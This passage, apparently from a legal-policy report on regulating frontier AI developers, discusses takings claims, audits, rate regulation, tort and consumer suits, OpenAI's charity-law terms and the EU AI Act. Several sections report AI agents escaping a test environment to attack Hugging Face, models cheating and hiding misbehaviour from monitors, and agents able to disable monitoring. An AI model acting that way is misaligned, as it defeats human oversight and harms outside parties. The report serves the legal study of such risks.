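An AI developer in California would try to distinguish *Stolfi* by pointing out that governments have regulated drugs for more than a century, while the first frontier safety law took effect in January 2026. The Supreme Court may clarify how much this difference matters. PhRMA (2026), the drug manufacturers' trade association, has petitioned it to decide the free-speech question and also whether companies in "highly regulated" industries categorically lack protected expectations in their trade secrets.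 If the Court rules for the manufacturers, states will have to rely more on the wording of each statute and less on an industry's general history of regulation.

### xAI's takings claim

California's training-data law, AB 2013, has no exception for trade secrets, and xAI made that central to its suit. xAI argued that publication would be an automatic taking because it would destroy the company's right to exclude others from the information, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*. The company also brought a more conventional claim under *Penn Central*, arguing that it had built its datasets expecting them to stay confidential.

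Judge Bernal rejected both theories at the preliminary stage because xAI had not identified its secrets precisely enough. As PPC Land (2026) reports, he accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret. But xAI conceded in its complaint that many developers' datasets overlap, and it did not allege that its datasets were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. Instead, it described the AI industry in general terms and relied on hypotheticals. Courts let companies file sensitive evidence under seal, so xAI could have described its secrets to the judge without revealing them to competitors.

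The summaries that xAI and its rivals had already published also made the claim harder to believe. xAI posted its own the day after it sued, though it insisted that the law might require more. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, gives the example of a developer that has invented a valuable method of filtering data. The developer could disclose in its summary that it filters its data, without explaining how.

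At the February hearing, xAI compared training data to ingredients, according to Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). The cigarette case also concerned ingredients, but Massachusetts wanted something close to each brand's recipe, whereas AB 2013 requires only a summary and lets developers give ranges for the size of some datasets. If California's attorney general demanded a complete list of sources and the share of training data from each, xAI's claim would look much more like the tobacco companies'.

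xAI's best argument concerns the past. The act covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before the governor signed it, and a company cannot undo a release to keep its data secret. Both Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, and a law firm's analysis on Mondaq suggest that this could strengthen the takings claim. Hattingh replies that the industry was so new that nobody could reasonably assume regulation would not follow. *Monsanto* supports him up to a point, because legal silence before 1972 did not protect the company's data. But pesticides already had a long history of regulation by then. xAI could still win on a particular dataset if it proved that the summary exposed something valuable, which it has not yet done.

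### Confidential filing, redaction and notice

A legislature can avoid most of these disputes by sending sensitive details to a regulator and publishing the rest. SB 53 takes this approach by allowing redactions, and Sokhansanj notes that it also keeps trade secrets out of the government's public reports. A company might abuse redaction by calling an embarrassing test result a trade secret. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring the developer to keep the original for five years and to describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret.

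The statute should also state who may see the confidential version and when the regulator may release it. It should not promise absolute secrecy. If a stolen model could disable hospital computers, the state would need to warn hospitals quickly, even if the warning revealed something about how the model worked. A clause allowing limited disclosure to prevent serious harm would give developers notice of this before they filed. Monsanto's claim to its later data failed because it had such notice.

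Notice works best if it comes before the developer submits the information, and preferably before it builds the model. If a legislature also wants information about older models, it could require confidential reports on those and public reports only on new ones.

### Auditors on the premises

Inspection raises another property claim because an owner normally has the right to keep people out. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), two growers challenged a California rule that let union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court ruled for the growers, six to three. Chief Justice Roberts held that the rule was automatically a taking because it took a right of access, however little it cost the growers, so *Penn Central*'s balancing test did not apply.

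Justice Stephen Breyer raised the concern in dissent that such a rule could threaten every factory inspection in the country. Roberts answered with an exception that lets the government require access as a condition of a benefit such as a permit, licence or registration, if the access is connected to the reason for the permit and roughly proportionate to the problem. He expected ordinary health and safety inspections to pass this test easily, but the organisers' visits were unrelated to any danger the farms posed to the public.

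Suppose the example statute stationed an auditor at a developer's offices all year. The auditor would have far more access than the organisers had, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants. The auditor's access would be clearly connected to safety if it covered containment tests, security logs and the staff who run them, but extending it to salary negotiations would be hard to justify.

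The audit duty needs careful drafting because it is separate from the licence. A developer that never releases a model doesn't need a licence, so it could argue that the state was demanding access without granting anything in return. To counter that argument, the legislature could make the auditor's access a condition of registering as a frontier developer or of operating models above the threshold. Without such a condition, the state could still argue that the access responds to a public danger, but it has little reason to risk relying on that argument alone.

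Two features of current proposals also help the state. In Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses its own auditor and admits it under a contract, whereas California's growers had no say over the organisers. Much of an audit can also take place through a secure login, and the Ninth Circuit repeated in *Stolfi* its earlier observation that "no one conceives of" ordinary disclosure duties as physical takings.

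Surprise inspections can also violate the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they complied. An AI statute should offer that chance except in an emergency.

### What the state owes when it sets the price

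Two decades after *Munn*, the Court accepted much of Justice Field's argument that a low enough price cap amounts to seizing property. In *Smyth v. Ames* (1898), it struck down Nebraska's caps on railway freight charges and held that a company is entitled to a fair return on the value of the property it uses to serve the public.

Regulators had trouble deciding what the property was worth. Justice Harlan told them to consider a railway's original cost, the cost of building it again, the market value of its shares and bonds, and its probable earnings. But a railway's share value and earnings depend on what it may charge, so regulators needed to know the rates before they could calculate the value that was supposed to determine them.

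The Court abandoned this approach in *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co.* (1944). The commission had valued a gas company's interstate business at about $34 million, based on what the company had actually invested, while the company wanted about $66 million. The Court upheld the commission's order. Justice Douglas wrote that the result mattered, not the method, and that investors should receive a return comparable to that of other businesses with similar risks, enough to keep the company financially sound and able to attract capital.

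Many regulators calculate the revenue a company needs with this formula:

**required revenue = operating cost + depreciation + tax + (allowed return × rate base)**

Depreciation is the share of past investment that the company writes off that year. The rate base is the investment, less past depreciation, on which the regulator lets the company earn a return. A hypothetical developer with operating costs of $20 billion, depreciation of $10 billion, no tax, a rate base of $50 billion and an allowed return of 10 percent would have a required revenue of 20 + 10 + 0 + (0.10 × 50), or $35 billion. The regulator then sets prices that should bring in that amount.

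Now suppose the regulator decides that $10 billion of the rate base went on data centres the developer doesn't need. If depreciation stays the same, required revenue falls to 20 + 10 + 0 + (0.10 × 40), or $34 billion. The developer still gets the $10 billion back over time, but earns no return on it.

A state can sometimes bar a utility from recovering an investment at all. In *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989), a Pennsylvania utility had put about $35 million into nuclear plants that it and its partners later cancelled. State law barred it from charging customers for plants that were not "used and useful", so it could recover neither the money nor a return on it. The Supreme Court upheld this because the loss was small relative to the utility's whole business, reducing its annual allowance by about 0.4 percent. Chief Justice William Rehnquist warned that a state might violate the Constitution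 if it kept switching rate-setting methods so that investors bore the losses on bad projects but never kept the gains from good ones.

For an AI developer, the hardest number to set would be the life of its assets. An electricity company can use a transmission line for decades, but a developer may replace a model within a year, and better chips can make older ones uneconomic long before they wear out. The invented developer's annual depreciation of $10 billion on a $50 billion base assumes its assets have five years left. If they have only two, depreciation rises to $25 billion and required revenue from $35 billion to $50 billion. Changing the allowed return by one percentage point would change required revenue by only $500 million.

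The regulator would also have to decide what belongs in the rate base. Failed training runs resemble Duquesne's cancelled plants, but researchers may learn from a failure how to train the next model. The same chips may serve customers and train a new model at different times of day. A state regulator would have to work out how much of a worldwide business's costs it could charge to local customers. Utility price cases often take most of a year, so the developer might withdraw the model before the regulator had set its price.

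A developer wouldn't always be entitled to higher prices because its model aged quickly. In *Market Street Railway Co. v. Railroad Commission* (1945), which concerned a failing San Francisco streetcar company, the Court held that the Constitution does not require the state to restore value lost to economic forces. If a competitor released a better model and customers left, the state would not have to make up the loss. The developer would have a claim if the state set a price that stopped it from recovering its investment in a model customers still wanted to use.

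The claim is strongest when a company must also keep serving customers at the state's price. In *Bowles v. Willingham* (1944), the Court upheld wartime rent caps without requiring a fair return for each landlord, partly because the law did not force anyone to rent out a home. More recently, drug companies failed to overturn federal controls on what Medicare pays for their drugs, although they argued that the programme was too large to leave. The Supreme Court refused to hear one of their appeals in May 2026 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Boehringer Ingelheim Pharmaceuticals Inc. v. HHS*, 2026). A state could probably cap what it pays for models on similar reasoning. The service duty would be much harder to defend that way, because it sets the price of private sales and makes the developer accept the customers.

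Ordinary safety rules don't require the state to protect a developer's return. If an audit law costs a developer an extra $1 billion a year, the developer must cover that cost, and the state need not ensure that it still earns 10 percent. If the state also controls prices, the $1 billion counts as an operating cost and raises the developer's required revenue from $35 billion to $36 billion. The state will generally have to let the developer charge its customers the difference.

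## Binding developers without a new safety statute

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, using public nuisance and unfair business practice laws that are much older than SB 53. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws. Several other bodies of general law can bind a frontier developer.

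| Body of law | Who can enforce it | What they must prove | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Injured people, sometimes states | Careless conduct caused an injury | Near misses and purely financial losses |
| Product liability | Injured people, sometimes states | A defect in a product caused an injury | Services and ideas |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Injured people | The activity qualifies and caused the harm that makes it dangerous | Activities that care could make safe |
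| Consumer protection | The FTC, state attorneys general, some private parties | A misleading claim or an unfair practice | Companies that promise little |
| Public nuisance | States, cities, people with a special injury | Unreasonable interference with a right the public shares | Remote risks, and products in some states |
| Charity law | Mainly state attorneys general | Directors abandoned the charity's purpose or broke their terms with the state | Developers that no charity controls |
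| Contracts | The buyer or insurer | The developer broke a term | Developers that refuse the deal |

### Negligence and defective products

To win a negligence case, an injured person must show that the developer owed a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the injury. Judges often decide whether a duty exists by asking how foreseeable the harm was. To decide whether the company took too little care, many use the formula Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under that formula, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

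The Hugging Face attack would support a fairly strong case on duty and breach. California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before they attacked, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. California law also bars a developer from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Athrappully (2026) in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*. The developer may still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

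The type of loss is a bigger obstacle. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a months-long leak drove thousands of people out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood, but California's Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover lost income because the leak had not damaged their property. If an AI agent disabled a shop's bank and cost the shop a week's sales, the shop's claim might fail for the same reason.

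In lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots, causation is usually the hardest element to prove because a user's own decision comes between the chatbot's words and the death. John Wihbey, a media professor quoted in Northeastern Global News' *Can an AI Chatbot Be Held Liable in Cases of Death?*, doubts that these suits will reshape the AI industry the way settlements reshaped the tobacco industry.

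Courts have mostly let the claims go forward without deciding who is right. In *Garcia*, the Florida chatbot case that later settled, Judge Conway held that the mother had adequately alleged a duty of care, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She also let a claim continue against Google as an alleged component maker, which could matter to a frontier developer whose model runs inside another company's app.

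In February 2026 a San Francisco court combined twelve cases against OpenAI, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide. Some of them, including the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, rely on strict product liability, which requires a defect but no proof of carelessness. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains their theory that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Under California's second test for a defect, a manufacturer whose design caused an injury must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

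In October 2026, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a product when it asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It also says it could not have known what the gunman planned. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI moved to dismiss them again on November 25 (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

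Plaintiffs may not need to prove that AI systems are products to hold developers liable. In a California case against Meta and YouTube over social media addiction, the judge held that platforms are not products, but the jury still found the companies negligent, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains. On June 9, 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict because the evidence showed that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content she saw. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026), AI plaintiffs are likely to copy that approach. Meta plans to appeal the verdict.

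The victims of a biological attack could sue an AI developer even if they had never used its model. They would have to show that the model gave the attacker real help that was not easy to find elsewhere, and the only proof might be in the developer's logs.

### Strict liability for dangerous activities

A company that blasts rock with dynamite must usually pay for the damage it causes, however careful it was. Courts use the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, to help decide which other activities this rule should cover. Its second edition lists six factors, and both sides in a suit against an AI developer could argue each of them.

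| Factor | For strict liability | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Agents have repeatedly entered outside systems | Most training runs and releases hurt nobody |
| Harm likely to be great | Developers themselves warn of mass deaths | The known escapes have been far less serious |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Nobody can reliably control the most capable models | Better isolation could have stopped the known escapes |
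| Not in common usage | Only a few companies train frontier models | Huge numbers of people use the finished models |
| Unsuitable for the place | An escaped agent can reach computers anywhere | No location would be safer, so the factor means little |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | No benefit could make up for a catastrophe | Models already help with medicine, research and software |

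The third edition keeps only two conditions. The activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Training a frontier model clearly meets the second condition, so the argument would be about whether reasonable care still leaves a highly significant risk.

In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to impose strict liability on the company that shipped it, because careful handling could have prevented the leak. OpenAI could make the same argument about its test environment, but it would then be describing its own negligence. The plaintiffs suing AI companies face a similar choice between negligence and strict liability. California says OpenAI failed to use adequate safeguards, which suits a negligence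 claim. Four nonprofits sued five developers on November 12, alleging in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that there is "no reliable method to control" the models. If they can prove that, it would help support a strict liability claim, though they did not bring one.

Releasing a model's weights to the public looks more dangerous in one respect, because the developer can never recall them. But the harm would then usually come from someone else's misuse, which is why courts have generally refused to treat selling handguns as an abnormally dangerous activity. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that courts should apply strict liability to both training and deployment. A court today would probably apply negligence where a known precaution would have prevented the harm, and might consider strict liability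 for training a model that nobody knew how to contain.

### Safety promises and public nuisance

Consumer law can make a voluntary promise binding. For example, a developer might advertise that it tests dangerous models only in isolated environments. The promise isn't a contract with the public, but if it is false and likely to influence customers, the developer has deceived them. The FTC can then sue under federal law, and state attorneys general can sue under similar state laws, even if no one has been hurt.

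The promise has to be specific enough to check. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The state alleges that the company gave safety 1 to 2 percent of its computing power after promising 20 percent, according to TokenFeed's *Florida sues OpenAI for building something that works too well* (2026). A judge can compare what was promised with what was given. A vague statement such as "We take safety seriously" would probably count as puffery, a boast that no reasonable customer relies on.

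In its complaint, California calls OpenAI's assurances about safety and security deceptive. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta contrasts them with the behaviour of models that cheat, hide their misbehaviour from monitors and attack outsiders. He also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could disable monitoring. OpenAI replies that every major developer faces the same problem and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July.

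A developer can avoid liability under deception law by promising less, or by openly changing its policy before it changes its conduct. SB 53 only partly fixes this, because developers write their own frameworks. Regulators can also sue over unfair practices, even if the developer made no false statement. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), a federal appeals court let the FTC use its unfairness power against a hotel chain whose weak security had exposed customers' data. The FTC must show that a practice causes consumers substantial injury, that they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it.

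The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this general law, but it can seek heavy penalties if the company later breaks a settlement order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of breaking such an order. In 2026 the FTC opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Adevărul's *Procurorul General al Californiei deschide o nouă anchetă după scandalul AI-urilor*, citing Reuters, calls it the first official US enforcement investigation focused on autonomous agents.

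States have moved faster. Fifteen of them, led by Iowa, demanded answers from OpenAI about an intrusion involving more than 17,000 actions (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Alabama then subpoenaed the company under its consumer protection law (MLex, 2026). On October 14, eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). The suits mainly concern harm to children and other vulnerable users, but they also ask judges to stop OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can make sure the models share human values.

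California is seeking $2,500 per violation, secure test environments and better monitoring, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The penalty depends almost entirely on how a judge counts violations. Attorney General Bonta refers to 80 known incidents, which would come to $200,000 if each counted once. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. The total was that high because the trial judge had counted each misleading communication as a violation.

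Public nuisance law offers a stronger remedy, because a court can order a company to stop. The Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI* notes that such an order effectively ended hydraulic gold mining in California in 1884. The miners had washed so much gravel into the rivers that it buried farms and worsened floods. That damage was visible and continuing, whereas much of the case against AI developers concerns harm that might happen. States also disagree about how far nuisance law reaches. California courts have used it to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply it to the marketing of opioids.

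The nonprofits want a judge to forbid all five developers to build anything more capable than their best current models. That goes well beyond the example statute, whose licence duty would allow a safe model. Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits must also have lost money or property, because California's unfair competition law requires this of private parties who sue. The state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that a doctors' association could meet this requirement with staff time it had diverted to fighting an insurer's policy, so the nonprofits may qualify. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that anyone could sue to prevent a disaster.

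Florida's request is more modest. In September it asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. A win for Florida would subject OpenAI, but not its competitors, to something close to the audit duty.

### OpenAI's terms with Delaware and California

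Charity law gives Delaware and California unusual influence over OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are everyone. When OpenAI proposed to free its business from the nonprofit's control, both states' attorneys general objected. In October 2025 they accepted a revised plan that kept the nonprofit in control and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose.

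The terms appear in Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The main ones on safety are:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' profits.
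- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety.
- The committee can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and may attend all the company's board meetings and see the same information as its directors.
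- California gets at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker voting rights for itself.

Senior executives must also be available to meet California's lawyers every quarter, and the state can charge the nonprofit for experts who review major transactions.

The second term is stricter than ordinary corporate law because it bars OpenAI's directors from weighing profit against the public purpose on safety issues. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance the two, and in Delaware only shareholders above a minimum holding can sue them for getting the balance wrong.

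The committee's power is weaker as a binding safety standard. The committee may stop a release, but the terms don't say when it must, and neither attorney general can order it to act. Its authority covers safety practices during development, so it could have reviewed the test environment from which the agents escaped. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit could also give up the special shares that give it control.

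OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without California's consent, and the state can take a dispute over it to the San Francisco Superior Court. The memorandum sets no fines. A judge could order OpenAI to restore any powers it had taken from the committee, but would have more trouble ruling that the committee had used its judgment badly.

Bonta opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, less than a year after he signed the agreement. A coalition that includes Economic Security California has urged him to reopen it, according to the Economic Security Project. His November suit reportedly makes claims for nuisance and unfair competition, which carry penalties and don't require him to prove that the nonprofit's directors failed in their duties. Charity law would not give him similar power over Google or Meta, because no charity controls them.

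### Government buyers and insurers

A government can also impose safety terms as a customer. A state hospital system could refuse to buy a model unless the developer let an auditor test its containment and reported every escape within 72 hours. If the developer broke those terms, the state could end the contract. Under the False Claims Act, a federal contractor that knowingly lies about meeting an important term may also owe three times the government's loss, and an employee who exposes the lie can receive a share of the money recovered.

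A state must act as a buyer rather than a regulator, though. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law. The Supreme Court held that the state was really regulating labour relations, which federal law did not allow. In 1993 the Court let a Massachusetts agency require a labour agreement on its own construction project, the clean-up of Boston Harbor. If Congress preempted state AI safety laws, a state would have a much better chance of keeping terms about the models it buys than of keeping a boycott of every developer with a poor safety record. A government buyer may also use its leverage to demand fewer restrictions, as in the dispute behind the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

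Insurers have long enforced safety rules. In the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler company inspected the boilers it insured because explosions cost it money. An insurer could similarly require a developer to isolate its test systems, and charge more or refuse cover if the developer didn't. But Anthropic said in a stock market filing, which the nonprofits quote, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. An insurer would therefore cap its policy, and would have little reason to prevent losses above the cap because it wouldn't have to pay for them.

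Congress dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Reactor operators must now buy private insurance and pay into a shared pool after a serious accident. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the act caps operators' liability at that amount. AI developers have no such insurance duty, and creating one would take a new statute.

### Why damages may come too late

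An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards, which is not true of a catastrophe. It calls for licensing and testing before deployment. Supporters of liability reply that a company that expects to pay for accidents will try to prevent them. The legal economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 that this incentive works badly if the harm could exceed the company's assets, or if victims might never sue successfully.

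Suppose a developer has $500 billion in assets and a safeguard costs $1 billion. If the safeguard cuts the chance of a $50 billion accident by five percentage points, it saves an expected $2.5 billion (0.05 × $50 billion). The developer would have to pay for that accident itself, so it buys the safeguard.

Suppose instead that the safeguard cuts the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in a thousand. The expected saving to society is $10 billion, ten times the safeguard's $1 billion cost. But the developer cannot lose more than the $500 billion it owns, so its expected saving is only 0.001 × $500 billion, or $500 million. A developer that cared only about money would skip the safeguard. If it thought victims had only an even chance of proving causation, its expected saving would halve to $250 million.

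There is some evidence that lawsuits change developers' conduct. Character Technologies stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in late 2025, while *Garcia* and similar cases were pending. After Florida asked for its injunction, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Both companies also faced bad publicity and the threat of new laws, so the suits may not be the only cause. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) suggests that judges could force companies to tighten safeguards even if lawmakers remain divided.

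To extend liability to catastrophes, Weil proposes that when a developer causes a small accident that could easily have become a disaster, courts add punitive damages that reflect the larger risk. The developer would then pay while it still had the money. The Hugging Face attack looks like a good candidate, but the Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damages will satisfy due process. It has also said that juries may not punish a company for harm to people outside the case. If Hugging Face proved $10 million in losses, punitive damages would probably stay below $100 million, far too little to cover the risk of a catastrophe.

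Liability therefore works much better for accidents whose damages developers can pay than for the ones that worry legislators most. A safety statute could still make liability more effective. For example, a developer that had to publish its containment tests would find it much harder to tell a jury later that nobody could have foreseen an escape.

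## The legal basis of the European Union's AI Act

American developers that sell models in Europe already have binding safety duties under the EU's AI Act. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the act to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Lawmakers did not have to classify developers as utilities, because EU law has no equivalent of Taft's classes. But the EU, like Congress, has only the powers its founding documents give it, and the power it used to pass the AI Act is mainly about trade.

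### Article 114

Article 114 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) lets the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, harmonise national laws. The measures must have as their object "the establishment and functioning of the internal market", the area in which goods, services, people and capital move freely between member states. Lawmakers must also aim for a high level of protection when a measure concerns health, safety or consumers. They can therefore pursue safety in a law about the market, but the aim of safety alone does not bring a law within Article 114.

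The EU learned this after it banned almost all tobacco advertising and sponsorship in 1998, using what is now Article 114. Germany sued, arguing that the ban was really a health measure and that the treaty did not let the EU harmonise national laws to protect health. Germany also pointed out that advertising at the point of sale, the main form still allowed, made up only 2 percent of the industry's advertising spending, and argued that the EU had nearly abolished the market it claimed to be improving.

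In *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled the whole directive. It held that the treaty gave the EU no "general power to regulate the internal market". Differences between national laws and an abstract risk that they might obstruct trade were not enough to justify an EU law. A law could aim to prevent future obstacles to trade only if those obstacles were likely, and any distortion of competition it removed had to be appreciable.

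The judges accepted that health may be a decisive factor in what a law requires, once the law meets the market conditions. The ban failed because much of it did nothing for trade. Forbidding tobacco advertisements on hotel ashtrays and parasols, for example, did not make those products easier to sell across borders. The EU could have banned tobacco advertisements in magazines, because magazines do cross borders and states were likely to start blocking those with such advertisements. The directive also let each state impose stricter rules and did not guarantee that products meeting the EU's own rules could circulate freely.

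A case note, *Case C-380/03, Federal Republic of Germany v. European Parliament and Council* (2007), records that the Court had never before annulled a directive for exceeding the power to harmonise national laws. The EU passed a narrower ban in 2003. Germany challenged that too and lost in 2006.

The judgment resembles *Lopez*, since both courts rejected an argument that would have turned a limited power into a general one. Article 114 can still support a product ban. In 2016 the Court of Justice upheld an EU ban on menthol cigarettes under that article because national rules on flavourings already differed and were likely to diverge further.

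### Why the AI Act uses it

The opening recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) address the points on which the tobacco directive failed. They record that some member states had already explored national AI rules and that differing rules could fragment the market. They also state that member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the act explicitly authorises it. The tobacco directive had no such guarantee of free movement. The act also relies on Article 16 of the same treaty, on data protection, but only for a few rules about police use of AI, such as remote face recognition.

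Statewatch reports that the Council's lawyers examined an early draft of the Act in 2022 and concluded that its main objective was to improve the internal market. That opinion concerned AI used by police and courts. Lawmakers added the duties on the most capable models later, and those duties are easier to challenge. The recitals don't name any member state that was about to regulate frontier models, so a developer could argue that the risk of conflicting national rules was only abstract.

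The developer would probably lose. A model crosses borders even more easily than a magazine, and having to pass different tests in 27 countries would be an obstacle to trade. Such differences can appear quickly. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois passed frontier AI laws within about a year of one another, and only Illinois requires an outside audit. Still, the EU's reliance on this article has critics. Engel (2025), in *Licence to Regulate*, describes the article as a default option for digital laws and doubts that it is always undisputed.

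Basing the act on the EU's power to regulate the internal market limits what member states can do themselves. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the Common Market Law Review, argues that the act's primary effect is probably to displace national rules, since it covers almost all AI systems but places substantive duties on only a fraction of them. France would therefore find it much harder than Illinois to add its own compulsory audit. Under Article 114, a state that wants a new, stricter rule after harmonisation needs new scientific evidence about the environment or the workplace, and a problem specific to that state, so a catastrophe that threatened all of Europe would not qualify.

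### Duties on the most capable models

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires all providers of general-purpose models to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Most must also keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from these last two duties unless the model has "systemic risk", the act's label for the most capable models. The Commission, the EU's executive, supervises providers through its AI Office.

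Further duties apply to models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, reproduced by activeMind.legal, the law presumes that a model has the capabilities that create this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. There is no revenue test. The Commission can also designate an equally capable model below the threshold. Unlike the regulator under the FRONTIER Act, it can lower the threshold as well as raise it.

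Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists four extra duties:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- monitor, report and address serious incidents;
- maintain adequate cybersecurity.

The risks include chemical and biological attacks, large-scale hacking and AI that escapes human control. The act does not specify how much risk is too much. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that supplies much of the missing detail. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the act. Until official technical standards exist, other companies must satisfy the Commission in some other way. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, but Meta refused in July 2025.

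Under the code, a signatory may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). The developer makes this determination itself, much as it writes its own framework under SB 53. But the Commission can question that judgment afterwards, and no California agency has a comparable role.

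The AI Act therefore requires most of the disclosures that the example statute does, although developers send most of the information to regulators and other companies instead of publishing it. The Act does not require a licence, so a developer can release a model without waiting for approval.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's main enforcement powers over these models, set out in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*, took effect on August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents. If those are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to source code if necessary. This testing is closer to ARI's plan for government examiners than to the private audits in Illinois.

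The Commission can then ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict sales or recall the model. These are requests under Article 93, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. If the developer offers its own remedy for a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. A developer with €40 billion in turnover could owe up to €1.2 billion, while California's maximum for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. The 7 percent limit mentioned in some press reports applies to prohibited uses of AI.

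### What a developer can argue in return

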